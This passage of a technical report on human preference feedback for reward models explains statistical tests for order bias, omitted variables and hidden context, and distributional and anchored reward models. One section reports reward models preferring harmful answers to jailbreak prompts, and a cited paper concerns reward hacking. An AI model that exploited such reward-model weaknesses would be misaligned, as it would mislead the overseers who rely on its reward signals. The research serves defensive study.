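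In preference data, the equivalent is the order in which operators see the answers. Pokharel and colleagues cite evidence that language models acting as judges are sensitive to it. Suppose three answers are equally good, but operators choose whichever comes first 60% of the time. With 60 votes per pair, the result depends on how the developer arranged the answers:

| Arrangement | A against B | B against C | C against A | Bradley-Terry result |
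|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 30–30 | 30–30 | 30–30 | Equal scores, perfect fit |
| A always first, B and C in random order | 36–24 | 30–30 | 24–36 | A leads by 0.41, perfect fit |
| A before B, B before C, C before A | 36–24 | 36–24 | 36–24 | Equal scores, chi-square of 7.2 |

The second arrangement is the most harmful because it inflates A's score without any sign of a problem in the fit. It could easily arise if a developer always showed a new model's answer first. The third produces a cycle among answers even though nobody prefers any of them to the others.

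If the software randomises the order and records it, the developer can simply count how often the first answer wins. Without an order effect this should be half the time, whatever the answers' scores. About 190 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 60%, and they can all be of different pairs. The developer can then add a constant $h$ for the first position:

$$P(A \text{ over } B \mid A \text{ first}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B)+h)}}$$

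In this example $h$ is 0.41. A single constant would miss the effect if half the operators favoured the first answer and half the second, because the two tendencies would cancel out.

### Why language-model data are a poor fit for these tests

Preference datasets for language models usually contain many questions, with two answers to each and one vote on each pair. Such data contain no loops, so if every answer has its own score, some set of scores will agree with every vote. Real reward models calculate scores from the text with shared parameters, so they can fit badly, but a bad fit may mean only that the model processes the text poorly. Finding out more requires tests that use recorded features of the answers or operators.

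Collecting several answers per question makes cycles possible, but the collection method may still rule them out. If an operator ranks four answers and the developer converts the ranking into six comparisons, they can't contain a circular triad, even if the ranking was arbitrary.

Loops also become scarce when operators judge only some of the pairs. If they judge a random tenth, Pokharel and colleagues' calculation implies that only a thousandth of the triads have all three pairs judged. For 100 answers, that is about 160 of 161,700 triads.

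With only one vote per pair, Singh and Davidov's approach needs extra information, either the amount of noise or a list of the options likely to form cycles. They simulated networks of 30 to 200 options in which about a third of the pairs had a single comparison, and gave the test a list of six suspect options. It detected the cycles 31% to 43% of the time. The simulated comparisons produced numerical margins, which carry more information than votes.

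A developer can get around these limits by collecting many votes on a few answers. For the three-group cycle, 24 votes per pair, or 72 in all, would give about an 80% chance of detection. If the majorities were only 55–45, the same chance would require about 260 votes per pair. Public leaderboards that compare whole chatbots can collect that many votes, but a cycle there might arise only because people asked different pairs of chatbots different kinds of questions.

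## Which tests can point to a particular missing variable?

Incompatible win rates show that a single score per answer doesn't fit the feedback, but they don't identify the cause. A developer who has recorded facts about the operators or the occasion can check whether any of these facts predicts the model's residuals. If one does, it either affects the feedback or is related to something that does.

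### Testing one candidate

Suppose the form in the hurry world includes a question about whether the operator is short of time, and half of the 200 operators answer yes. The learner doesn't receive their replies and predicts a 0.7 chance of the detailed answer for every operator.

| Operators | Chose the detailed answer | Predicted | Sum of residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hurried | 50 | 70 | −20 |
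| 100 unhurried | 90 | 70 | +20 |

The *score test*, also known as the Lagrange multiplier test, measures whether the residuals follow the candidate variable more closely than chance would allow. (The name refers to the slope of the log-likelihood and has nothing to do with the scores of the answers.) If $z$ is 1 for an unhurried operator and 0 for a hurried one, the statistic is

$$S = \frac{\left(\sum_i z_i\,(y_i - \hat p_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,(z_i - \hat z_i)^2}$$

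Here $y_i$ is 1 if operator $i$ chose the detailed answer, $\hat p_i$ is the model's prediction, and $\hat z_i$ is the best linear prediction of the candidate from the variables already in the model. This model contains only a constant, so $\hat z_i$ is 0.5 for everyone. The numerator is 20² = 400 and the denominator is 200 × 0.21 × 0.25 = 10.5, so $S \approx 38$. If hurry made no difference, $S$ would follow a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and would reach 38 in fewer than one in a billion datasets.

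The developer only has to fit the original model, so testing many candidates takes little computation. SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure* calls the test statistic a residual chi-square, and statsmodels' *LogitResults.score_test* provides the test as a check for omitted variables. With a large reward model, the residuals should come from comparisons outside the training data, because the model may have fitted its training votes so closely that little variation is left to explain.

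The *likelihood-ratio test* requires fitting a second model that includes the candidate. The statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood:

$$2\left(50\ln\tfrac{50}{70} + 50\ln\tfrac{50}{30} + 90\ln\tfrac{90}{70} + 10\ln\tfrac{10}{30}\right) \approx 41$$

The two tests give nearly the same result, as they usually do in large samples. The second model also estimates the effect, here a gap of about 2.2 on the Bradley-Terry scale.

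When operators compare many different pairs, the developer has to combine a trait like hurry with some feature of the answers, such as length. Hurry has the same value for both answers in a comparison, so by itself it cancels out of the difference between their scores. Hurry multiplied by the difference in length can affect that score difference. If the software shows the answers in random order and the developer adds hurry alone, the test only checks whether hurried operators favour the first answer, and it would miss their preference for short ones. To test a trait, the developer therefore has to guess which feature of the answers it leads operators to weigh differently.

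Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a related method from psychological testing, *differential item functioning*, for finding groups who understand a word like "helpful" differently. It compares people from different groups who give similar ratings overall and looks for items that the groups still rate differently. Unlike repeat agreement, it could reveal a group that consistently misreads an instruction, provided the developer has recorded each person's group and each criterion has several items.

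### A test with a misleading name

A developer with no candidate variable in mind might look for patterns in the model's predictions. Ramsey's 1969 RESET test adds powers of a regression model's predictions, such as their squares, to its inputs. If the model is correct, these added inputs shouldn't significantly improve the fit, according to the software company Estima's manual.

The statistics program Stata calls RESET "ovtest", short for "omitted variables test". Baum (2009), in *Ramsey test interpretation*, objects to the name because the test only checks the functional form of the variables already in the model. Wooldridge (2011), in *Interpretation RESET-Test*, gives a short argument for the same view. If an operator's rating depends linearly on an answer's length and on a second, unrecorded variable, and the average of that variable changes linearly with length or doesn't change, then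 the average rating is also linear in length, and RESET has no curve to detect.

RESET would not detect the large lack of fit in the earlier table of medical and casual questions. The learner's prediction was the same for every answer, so its square can't explain any differences.

RESET could detect that operators prefer medium-length answers to both long and short ones. It could also detect an omitted variable whose average follows a curve as answer length changes. But improving a model can make it fail the test after it had passed. In Wooldridge's example, the outcome depends on the square of a variable unrelated to the other inputs. The model passes when that variable is missing and fails when the analyst adds it without its square.

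### Do people weigh a feature differently?

McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, offer a test for weights that vary across people, which works even if nobody has recorded anything about the people. The developer first fits a model in which everyone gives each feature the same weight. For every option $i$ and every suspect feature $t$, the developer then calculates an artificial variable:

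$$z_{ti} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x_{ti} - \bar x_t\right)^2$$

Here $x_{ti}$ is the option's value on the feature, and $\bar x_t$ is the average over the available options, weighted by their predicted chances of being chosen. A likelihood-ratio test then shows whether the artificial variables improve the fit. If some people love detail and others hate it, the most and least detailed options will attract more choices than a model with a single weight for detail can explain.

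In the earlier three-way choice between a detailed, a medium and a short answer, the 200 operators in the two-camps world split 140, 0 and 60. The best-fitting single weight for detail predicts about 111, 58 and 31, giving a chi-square of about 146. In the coin-toss world, the split is 120, 40 and 40. The same weight fits best, but the chi-square is only about 10. Both results are significant, but with just one set of answers they could also mean that everyone disliked something about the medium answer, so the developer needs to repeat the comparison with other sets.

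The test may need a lot of data. McFadden and Train simulated 1,000 choices among three options, giving half the people a weight of 1.5 on one feature and the other half −0.5. At the 5% significance level, the test detected the difference only 8.2% of the time. They note that this pattern is hard to distinguish from extra random noise. When half the people cared only about one feature and half only about another, the test detected the difference 39.8% of the time. Because the test has low power, they suggest using a lenient significance level when checking whether a model already allows for enough variation.

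They also applied the test to a survey in which 4,654 people chose among vehicles running on different fuels. It rejected the hypothesis that everyone weighted the vehicles' features the same way, and suggested that people differed over features such as vehicle size, luggage space and operating cost. But McFadden and Train warn that the results for individual features do not reliably show which ones people weigh differently. Even a correct result would identify a feature people disagree about without showing which kinds of people value it more or less.

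### Swapping judgments within matched pairs

People may also respond to something that is missing from the records altogether. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test for whether experts use such information to predict an outcome. If they don't, their predictions and the outcome should be independent once the recorded features are known. The test has four steps:

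1. Pair up cases whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Within each pair, swap the two expert predictions with probability one half, leaving the outcomes where they are.
3. Repeat this many times to produce a large number of shuffled datasets.
4. Count how often the experts' predictions do at least as well in a shuffled dataset as in the real one.

If the experts had only the recorded features to work with, swapping would be as likely to improve their accuracy as to reduce it.

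Alur and colleagues tried this on 3,617 emergency-room patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. They treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return within 30 days of being sent home. The recorded features were the nine that make up the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk.

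The doctors' decisions were correct 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a risk score above 1 would have been correct 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients who had one of these outcomes, compared with the doctors' 99%. But the doctors knew something that the score left out. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical features, swapping the decisions within each pair changed the number of errors in 44 pairs, adding errors in 42 and removing them in two. If the doctors had no extra information, a split at least this favourable to them would be as unlikely as getting 42 or more heads in 44 coin tosses.

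The test doesn't identify what the doctors knew. The researchers suggest it could be whether a patient takes blood thinners, which the score doesn't include. Another explanation, which gives the doctors less credit, is that admission itself may have affected the outcome, since a patient in hospital is more likely to receive urgent treatment. The researchers think this is much less of a problem at these hospitals because specialists usually decided on treatment and the data include discharged patients who came back. They still list such effects as a limitation of the method.

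The test is hard to apply to AI feedback mainly because it needs outcomes as well as judgments. A developer could use it where operators predict something checkable, such as which of two programs will pass a set of tests. A preference for short answers has no outcome to check, but the developer could use a second operator's vote on the same comparison instead. The test would then detect things that both operators noticed and the features omit, such as a factual error. It would miss anything that affected only one operator, such as being in a hurry or having a taste the other didn't share.

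Matching is also difficult for text, because two prompts are rarely identical. Pairing similar cases can raise the false-alarm rate, since experts might have treated them differently because of their recorded features. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proved that when the features are continuous, any test whose false-alarm rate never exceeds 5%, whatever the data look like, will detect a real dependence at most 5% of the time. The developer therefore has to assume something about the data, for example that people's judgments change smoothly with the features.

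Shah and Peters propose a more practical test for a recorded candidate such as hurry. The developer predicts the votes from the other features, separately predicts the candidate from the same features, and checks whether the two sets of residuals are correlated. The developer can use any regression method that predicts accurately enough. The score test is similar but uses a linear model for the candidate. Both tests can miss effects that cancel out. If hurry pushes operators towards short answers on medical questions and towards long ones on casual questions, the average correlation may be zero.

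Information that passes such a test may still make no difference to what the system should do. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) compared radiologists' readings of chest X-rays with a model's predictions, focusing on the tenth of cases where the two disagreed most. The radiologist's reading left the best decision unchanged in about 11% of these cases when missed diseases and false alarms were counted as equally bad, and in about 97% when false alarms were counted as five times as bad. Similarly, recording hurry in the running example improves the forecast, but hurried operators are evenly split, so a chatbot meant to give people the answer they are more likely to choose could still give everyone the detailed one.

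### How much could the recorded features explain?

Before searching for new variables, a developer should know whether the model has made full use of the old ones. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, measure this as

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{baseline error} - \text{model's error}}{\text{baseline error} - \text{lowest achievable error}}$$

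The baseline is a naive rule such as guessing at random. A lookup table that predicts the average past response for each combination of recorded features gives an estimate of the lowest achievable error. This extends the idea of pure error by treating any two cases with the same recorded features as repeats.

| Task | Baseline error | Error of best theory | Error of lookup table | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
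| Predict how people value a lottery | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| Predict the last of eight imitation coin flips | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

In the lottery task, 179 students stated the smallest certain payment they would accept instead of each of 50 lotteries. Prospect theory made large errors, but almost no other rule using the same prizes and probabilities could have done better, so any substantial improvement would have to come from new variables. In the other task, people tried to write down sequences that looked like coin flips, and the theories predicted the eighth flip from the first seven. The sequences contained a good deal of structure that the theories had missed, so it made sense to improve the theories before looking for new variables.

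High completeness doesn't show whether the remaining error is noise or a missing variable. In the hurry world, a learner that predicts 0.7 for everyone has an average squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a learner that always predicts 0.5. Without a record of hurry, the lookup table can't improve on 0.21, so the learner is 100% complete. Once the developer records hurry, the table's error falls to 0.17 and the same learner is 50% complete. Comparing the errors of lookup tables with and without a candidate variable thus shows how much that variable can reduce prediction error.

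Fudenberg and colleagues divided the students into three groups by how they had valued five of the lotteries. With a separate table for each group, the error was 55.45 instead of 65.58, which suggests that lasting differences between people explained part of the apparent noise. The size of the gain is uncertain because the standard errors were about 6 and 3 and the two figures came from different test sets.

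A lookup table also needs many responses for each combination of features, which is impossible when the input is free text. A flexible machine-learning model can replace the table, but it may miss patterns too, making the tested model look more complete than it is. The tested model can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit anything. Fudenberg and Liang (2020) therefore recommend also measuring how closely a theory can fit arbitrary behaviour. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) instead judges a theory by the whole range of predictions it allows, which penalises theories whose parameters permit many poor fits.

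### Comparing a simple model with a neural network

Completeness measures how much a model misses but doesn't show what. The obvious next step is to look at the cases with the largest residuals, but in a large dataset many of those may be flukes. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, express the problem as

$$E\left[(y - g)^2\right] = E\left[(f - g)^2\right] + \sigma^2$$

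where $y$ is the observed response, $f$ the true pattern, $g$ the simple model's prediction and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. They suggest training a neural network on the same data and comparing the simple model with the network's predictions instead of the raw responses. If the network's errors are small compared with the noise, the gaps between the two models are a better guide to what the simple one lacks.

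They applied this to about 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a driverless car should spare. Their simple model, which was logistic like Bradley-Terry, gave each type of character a value and included penalties for swerving and for pedestrians who crossed illegally. Ordinary significance tests would have helped little, because even trivial effects become significant with so much data, and there were over 11,000 possible three-way combinations of features.

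The simple model's predictions differed most from the network's when a person was crossing illegally and an animal was crossing legally. In one such dilemma, the simple model predicted that 70% of participants would sacrifice the person, while the network predicted 27%, and 30% actually did. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favours humans over animals regardless of the other circumstances. They then repeated the process, grouping the differences by hand and turning each group into a new feature. Developers can now also use language models for this step. After four rounds, the simple model's accuracy had risen from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's.

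Patterns that researchers find by searching data may be accidental, so the team registered their predictions in advance and ran new experiments with 2,086 participants. They predicted that people would be less willing to save a criminal than another human when the alternative was saving a dog, and this held in all 18 comparisons. Seven of the eight further effects they predicted in two other experiments were statistically significant.

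The largest raw residual came from a dilemma between four people and four animals, in which 99.4% of 649 responses sacrificed the people. The network predicted 17%, and in 44 similar dilemmas the figure was between 11% and 26%. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the data are noisy and that the simple model's different prediction was right. But if the true rate were 17%, the observed share would be more than 50 standard errors too high, so independent random errors can't explain it. Something specific must have happened, such as a fault in the display or one person submitting hundreds of responses. In this report's terms, that cause is a missing variable, although it has nothing to do with morality.

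The network's inputs only described the dilemma, so it couldn't have learned about a cause outside that description. Comparing two models reveals which recorded features the simpler one uses badly, but it can't reveal a variable that neither model receives. A developer should also look at the raw residuals and investigate any that are too large to be explained by chance.

### Many candidates, few operators

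Testing many candidates produces false alarms. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 200 operators in two equal groups, this raises the gap that counts as significant:

| Candidates tested | Chi-square needed | Gap needed between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 13 percentage points |
| 20 | 9.1 | 20 percentage points |
| 11,000 | 21 | 30 percentage points |

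The 40-point effect of hurry would pass even the strictest of these, but many real effects would not. A developer with enough data can instead use half of it to search for candidate variables and the other half to test only the best few.

A candidate can also pass because it is related to the true cause. Suppose 80 of the 100 hurried operators and 20 of the unhurried ones use a phone, and the device has no effect. Phone users would choose the detailed answer 58% of the time and everyone else 82%, giving a chi-square of about 14. A developer who had recorded only the device might redesign the phone interface unnecessarily. If the developer also recorded hurry, adding it to the model before device reduces the expected gap between devices to zero. However, when two candidates almost always occur together, the data may show that at least one of them matters without showing which.

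The standard tests assume independent votes, which is wrong if each operator votes many times. Suppose 20 operators cast ten votes each and the correlation between one operator's votes is 0.3. If the tested trait is fixed for each operator, the variance of the sum in the score test's numerator is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times what the formula assumes. The test would flag an irrelevant trait, such as having a birthday on an even date, about 31% of the time instead of 5%.

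The solution is to treat each operator's votes as one cluster. The developer multiplies each residual by $z_i - \hat z_i$, adds up the products for each operator, and estimates the variance from how much these totals vary. *On Generalized Score Tests* (Boos, 1990) describes score tests with variances estimated from the data in this way. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) uses clustered standard errors to study which annotators' labels are hardest to predict. With few operators, even clustered estimates are unreliable, and recruiting more people helps more than collecting more votes from the same people.

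The developer can also shuffle the data, as long as the shuffle keeps related votes together. To test a trait of the operators, the developer should reassign the trait among operators and leave each person's votes intact. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* also keeps related votes together when it tests whether strong preferences predict agreement with another annotator. It averages the votes on each pair of answers, then shuffles the pairs within a subject area. The test assumes that pairs within an area would be interchangeable if preference strength made no difference.

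### When no candidate passes

A search for a missing variable may find nothing because nobody recorded the right one. A model can fit perfectly without that variable, as the earlier probit example showed.

Poor measurement can also hide a cause. If a quarter of the operators in each group misreport whether they are in a hurry, the gap between the groups shrinks from 40 percentage points to 20, and the expected chi-square falls from 38 to about 9.5. That would still be significant in a single test, but only barely after correcting for twenty tests.

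Reporting the range of effects that the data allow is more informative than reporting only that a candidate variable failed. Suppose the developer compares 100 younger operators with 100 older ones and finds a gap of 2 percentage points. The standard error is about 6.5 points, so the 95% range runs from −11 to +15. This rules out an age effect as large as the effect of hurry, but a 10-point gap is still quite possible.

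## Can a reward model report how much of the feedback it cannot explain?

A developer with no candidate variable to test can have the reward model estimate how much it is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced *distributional preference learning* (DPL), in which the model outputs a spread of possible scores for each answer instead of one. A wide spread suggests that people's opinion of the answer depends on something outside the model's inputs. In the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*, one of the method's inventors said its main use is detecting this hidden context.

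### Two ways to represent a spread

The *mean-and-variance* version gives each answer a normal distribution with mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$. To predict a vote, it draws one score for each answer and picks the higher. The chance that $a$ wins is

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{w}\right), \qquad d = \hat\mu_a - \hat\mu_b, \qquad w^2 = \hat\sigma_a^2 + \hat\sigma_b^2$$

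where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the operator's actual choice. Suppose the detailed answer's mean is 2.6 points above the short one's, and their standard deviations are 3 and 4. Then $w$ is 5, so the predicted share for the detailed answer is $\Phi(0.52)$, or 70%. The loss is 0.36 when an operator chooses the detailed answer and 1.20 when one chooses the short answer. Training widens the spreads when votes go against the means more often than the model predicts, and narrows them when votes are more one-sided than predicted.

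The *categorical* version divides the scale into evenly spaced values $u_1 < u_2 < \dots < u_n$ and gives each answer a probability for every value. Its loss is

$$-\log\left(\sum_{i>j} \hat p(u_i \mid a)\,\hat p(u_j \mid b) + \tfrac12 \sum_i \hat p(u_i \mid a)\,\hat p(u_i \mid b)\right)$$

The first sum is the chance that $a$ draws the higher value, and the second counts ties as half a win. Unlike a normal distribution, which has only one peak, this version can put probability at both ends of the scale to represent an answer that half the operators love and half hate.

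### The share of variance explained

Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise a whole dataset with a version of the *r-squared* statistic from regression:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu_a]}{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu_a] + \mathrm{E}[\hat\sigma_a^2]}$$

The numerator of r-squared is the variance of the mean scores across answers, which the model can explain from the text. The denominator adds the average variance within each answer's score distribution, which the model can't explain. If the mean scores have a variance of 3 and the average variance within an answer is 1, r-squared is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75.

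They first tried the method on an artificial problem. Each option is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 is worth exactly $a$. An option at 0.8 or above is worth either $2a$ or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip, so its average worth is still $a$.

An ordinary reward model ranked the options almost exactly by Borda count, as the theorem predicts. Under Borda count, the options at 1.0 and 0.45 tie, each winning 55% of its comparisons, although the option at 1.0 is worth more than twice as much on average. DPL correctly gave wide spreads to the options above 0.8, where the coin mattered. The r-squared for this problem, calculated from the true values, is about 0.34.

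### Helpful and harmless answers

The main experiment, from 2023, used the helpfulness and harmlessness judgments in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on each kind of judgment separately, and another on both together with no label showing which criterion applied.

| Version of DPL | r-squared, helpful data | r-squared, harmless data | r-squared, combined data |
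|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-and-variance | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Categorical | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions had their lowest r-squared on the combined data, where the researchers knew a variable was missing. But the original prompts often revealed the criterion, so the researchers had made it harder to infer by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original annotator, the two agreed 63% of the time. The experiment shows that DPL can detect a strong, deliberately hidden conflict, but r-squared might fall less on the original data.

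The researchers also tested whether the spread could help with *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They collected 187 pairs of answers to such prompts, one safe and one harmful, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher. For the "risk-averse" results, they ranked answers by the 1st percentile of their score distributions instead of the mean. In a normal distribution, the 1st percentile is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean.

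| Reward model | Accuracy on helpfulness | Preferred the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpful data only | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Standard, harmless data only | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Standard, combined data | 68.2% | 25.1% |
| Mean-and-variance, combined data | 68.4% | 30.5% |
| The same, risk-averse | 66.4% | 20.3% |
| Categorical, combined data | 66.2% | 32.1% |
| The same, risk-averse | 66.2% | 13.4% |

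The risk-averse categorical model scored the harmful answer higher in 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard combined model. Harmful answers tended to get wide spreads because they did well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so scoring by the 1st percentile penalised them heavily. Without this penalty, both DPL models did worse than the standard one. Risk aversion lowered the mean-and-variance model's accuracy by 2 percentage points. It did not lower the categorical model's accuracy, which was already 2 points below the standard model's.

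These figures describe the preferences of reward models, not the behaviour of chatbots trained on them. Risk aversion can also do harm when the missing variable is a minority's need. In the college-aid example, the answer that mentions the Pell Grant has a mean value of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4. The 1st percentile of a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation is about −9, while leaving the grant out has a value of 0 for everyone. A risk-averse chatbot would therefore leave it out, even if DPL had estimated the mean and spread perfectly.

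### What a low r-squared can show

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe $1 - r^2$ as the proportion of variance that hidden context causes. This is correct by their definition, which counts random errors of judgment as hidden context, so a low $r^2$ doesn't necessarily mean that a variable is missing. For example, if the answers' true scores have a variance of 1, and every judgment adds an independent random error with a variance of 1, $r^2$ is 0.5 with no variable missing.

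The 200 operators have only two possible answers, so the mean-and-variance model's r-squared depends entirely on the predicted vote share. At 70%, r-squared is 0.12 whether the operators come from the same-odds, hurry, two-camps or coin-toss world.

The coin-flip problem has the same weakness. Suppose we replace the hidden coin with chance errors, flipping a new coin for each option above 0.8 in every comparison. The vote shares stay the same in the 96% of pairs with at most one option above 0.8. In the other 4%, the higher option wins 62.5% of the time instead of 75%. The true r-squared is still 0.34. DPL's formula fits the random version better because it draws the two scores independently, whereas a real missing variable often affects both options at once.

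The contrast between datasets is better evidence. Each single-criterion dataset has its own noise, and pooling them would not by itself add more. With both sets of scores on the same scale, the mean-and-variance model's r-squared for the combined data would be about 0.83 if the criteria agreed perfectly and about 0.42 if they were unrelated. The observed 0.53 falls between the two, as expected from criteria that sometimes conflict.

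A difference in training complicates even this contrast. To keep the number of training steps similar, the researchers trained the single-criterion models on each comparison twice and the combined model on each comparison once. Training on the same votes twice may make a model's predictions more confident and raise its r-squared. The published values also have no margins of error.

The absolute values of r-squared are even less informative. Switching from the mean-and-variance version to the categorical one lowered r-squared on the helpful data by 0.26, slightly more than it fell between the harmless and combined data within the mean-and-variance version. This is probably in part because the researchers stabilised the categorical model's training with a small reward for spreading out its probabilities, which tends to lower r-squared. Developers should therefore compare values only between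 models of the same design.

A more direct test would train the same model on the same combined data twice, once with the criterion in its input and once without. If r-squared were higher with the criterion, the criterion would account for part of the spread. Like the residual tests, this test requires a recorded candidate, but DPL can help the developer find one by first showing which answers have unusually wide spreads. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading those answers.

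### Uncertainty from scarce data

A reward model can also be uncertain because it has seen too few votes. If 140 of 200 operators choose the detailed answer, the standard error of the Bradley-Terry score gap is about 0.15. With 20,000 votes in the same proportion, it falls to about 0.015. The spread in DPL doesn't shrink with more votes, because it describes variation in the feedback. If both answers have the same spread, the standard deviation stays at about 1.35 times the gap between their means.

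*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures uncertainty from limited data separately from disagreement between human ratings. For the first, it trains several copies of a model that estimates the value of actions and measures how much the copies disagree. For the second, it collects several human ratings of each action and measures how much they differ. It then adjusts the action's score for both.

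This assumes that errors in the reward can be large only where at least one of the measures is high. The simulated robot hand from earlier could be an exception. With enough ratings, the people and the models might all agree, so both measures would be low even though the reward was wrong.

The effect of penalising uncertainty depends on the kind of uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* derives confidence bounds for learned scores and chooses the answer with the highest lower bound from several candidates. This resembles DPL's risk aversion, but more data would narrow the bounds and remove most of the penalty. DPL's penalty would remain for any answer that people continued to judge differently.

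A developer may need both measures. On a prompt unlike anything in the training data, DPL's estimate of the spread is unreliable, so a narrow spread doesn't show that people would agree.

### Can comparisons determine the mean and the spread?

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies models that give each answer a normal distribution, like the mean-and-variance version of DPL. It proves that comparisons alone can't determine the means and standard deviations, because the predicted votes stay the same if you add the same number to every mean, or multiply every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number.

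Neither change affects r-squared. But operators usually compare answers to the same prompt, so the added number can differ between prompts, which does affect r-squared. For example, if two prompts each have two answers with means of 0.5 and −0.5, and every answer has a variance of 0.25, r-squared is 0.5. Adding 3 to both means for the second prompt raises r-squared to 0.91, but the model still predicts the same 92% majority in each pair.

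In practice, a reward model's shared parameters produce some reward level for each prompt, but the votes don't determine that level. Calculating r-squared within each prompt avoids this problem, but with only two answers per prompt, the result is just another measure of how one-sided the predicted vote is.

Fang and colleagues' solution is to grade individual answers against two fixed standards, or *anchors*, such as "acceptable" and "good". Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that an answer passes the lower threshold $\tau_1$ and the higher threshold $\tau_2$, and let $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. The standard deviation $s$ and mean $r$ are then

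$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. An answer that passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer that passes the first 98% of the time and the second 50% also has a mean of 1, but its standard deviation is about 0.5. Because the thresholds are the same for every prompt, they also fix the absolute level, which comparisons don't determine.

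If the thresholds are too close together, the two grades are nearly redundant, and if they are too extreme, almost every answer passes or fails, so the thresholds should avoid both. Fang and colleagues also prove an error bound that depends mainly on the smaller dataset, so collecting more comparisons can't make up for having very few grades.

### Anchors in practice

In simulations with known means and spreads, the anchored model recovered both better than a model without anchors, even when the researchers corrupted up to 40% of the grades. The researchers then tried the method on four datasets with several votes per comparison, training on the share of votes for each answer instead of the majority choice. Only three of these datasets contain human disagreement, because the "annotators" in the fourth, PersonalLLM, are ten reward models.

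The results below are for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. The anchored column gives the range across three sources of grades.

| Training data | Benchmark | Bradley-Terry | Mean and variance | With anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 44.7% | 48.1% | 55.6–67.0% |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 55.6% | 56.8% | 55.7–56.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | RewardBench | 72.2% | 68.7% | 72.7–74.9% |
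| HelpSteer2 | PPE-P | 57.3% | 56.3% | 56.7–57.4% |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 69.1% | 65.7% | 70.0–71.6% |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 59.0% | 58.0% | 58.3–60.2% |
| PersonalLLM | RewardBench | 71.3% | 70.6% | 70.3–71.7% |
| PersonalLLM | PPE-P | 57.5% | 57.8% | 58.2–58.8% |

Predicting a variance without anchors did not consistently help. Anchors usually helped on RewardBench, but the largest gain was over a baseline that did worse than guessing. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the differences were small. Among 8-billion-parameter models trained on HelpSteer2, the anchored ones scored 87.6% to 88.8% on RewardBench, and the unanchored mean-and-variance model scored 88.2%.

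The gains may have little to do with measuring disagreement, because the anchored models learned from the grades of strong AI judges and the other models did not. The grades came from Skywork, an existing reward model with a baseline score of 93.1% on RewardBench, and from two DeepSeek models acting as judges. Giving a Bradley-Terry model the same grades would show how much of the improvement came from this extra information.

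The grades also fit the theory poorly. The formula estimates an answer's spread from how often it passes each threshold, but Skywork gives an answer the same score every time, and the researchers turned off random sampling in the DeepSeek judges, so each answer always passes or always fails a given threshold. The model's estimated spread may partly reflect how hard it is to predict the judge's grade from the text, rather than how much people disagree. Grades from several people for each answer would fit the theory better.

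Fang and colleagues also discarded comparisons with evenly split votes, which are among the most informative about disagreement. In their language-model experiments, they didn't check whether the predicted spreads matched how much annotators disagreed. They found that choosing answers by a low percentile led to higher scores from a separate reward model. But that model gives each answer a single score, so the result can't show whether the method served people with different preferences.

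### Linking two votes by the same person

Even a perfectly measured spread would include both noise and lasting differences between people. Separating them requires information about who voted. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that no method that minimises an average loss over anonymous comparisons can reliably estimate how much score gaps vary between people. It also shows that linking pairs of votes by the same person is enough for a good approximation.

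The method trains a second model to predict how likely one person is to make two given choices. Let $J_1$ be its prediction that someone would choose the detailed answer twice, and $J_2$ its prediction that they would choose the detailed answer once and the short one once, in that order. The estimated variance of the score gap across people is

$$V = \frac{J_1 - (J_1 + J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}$$

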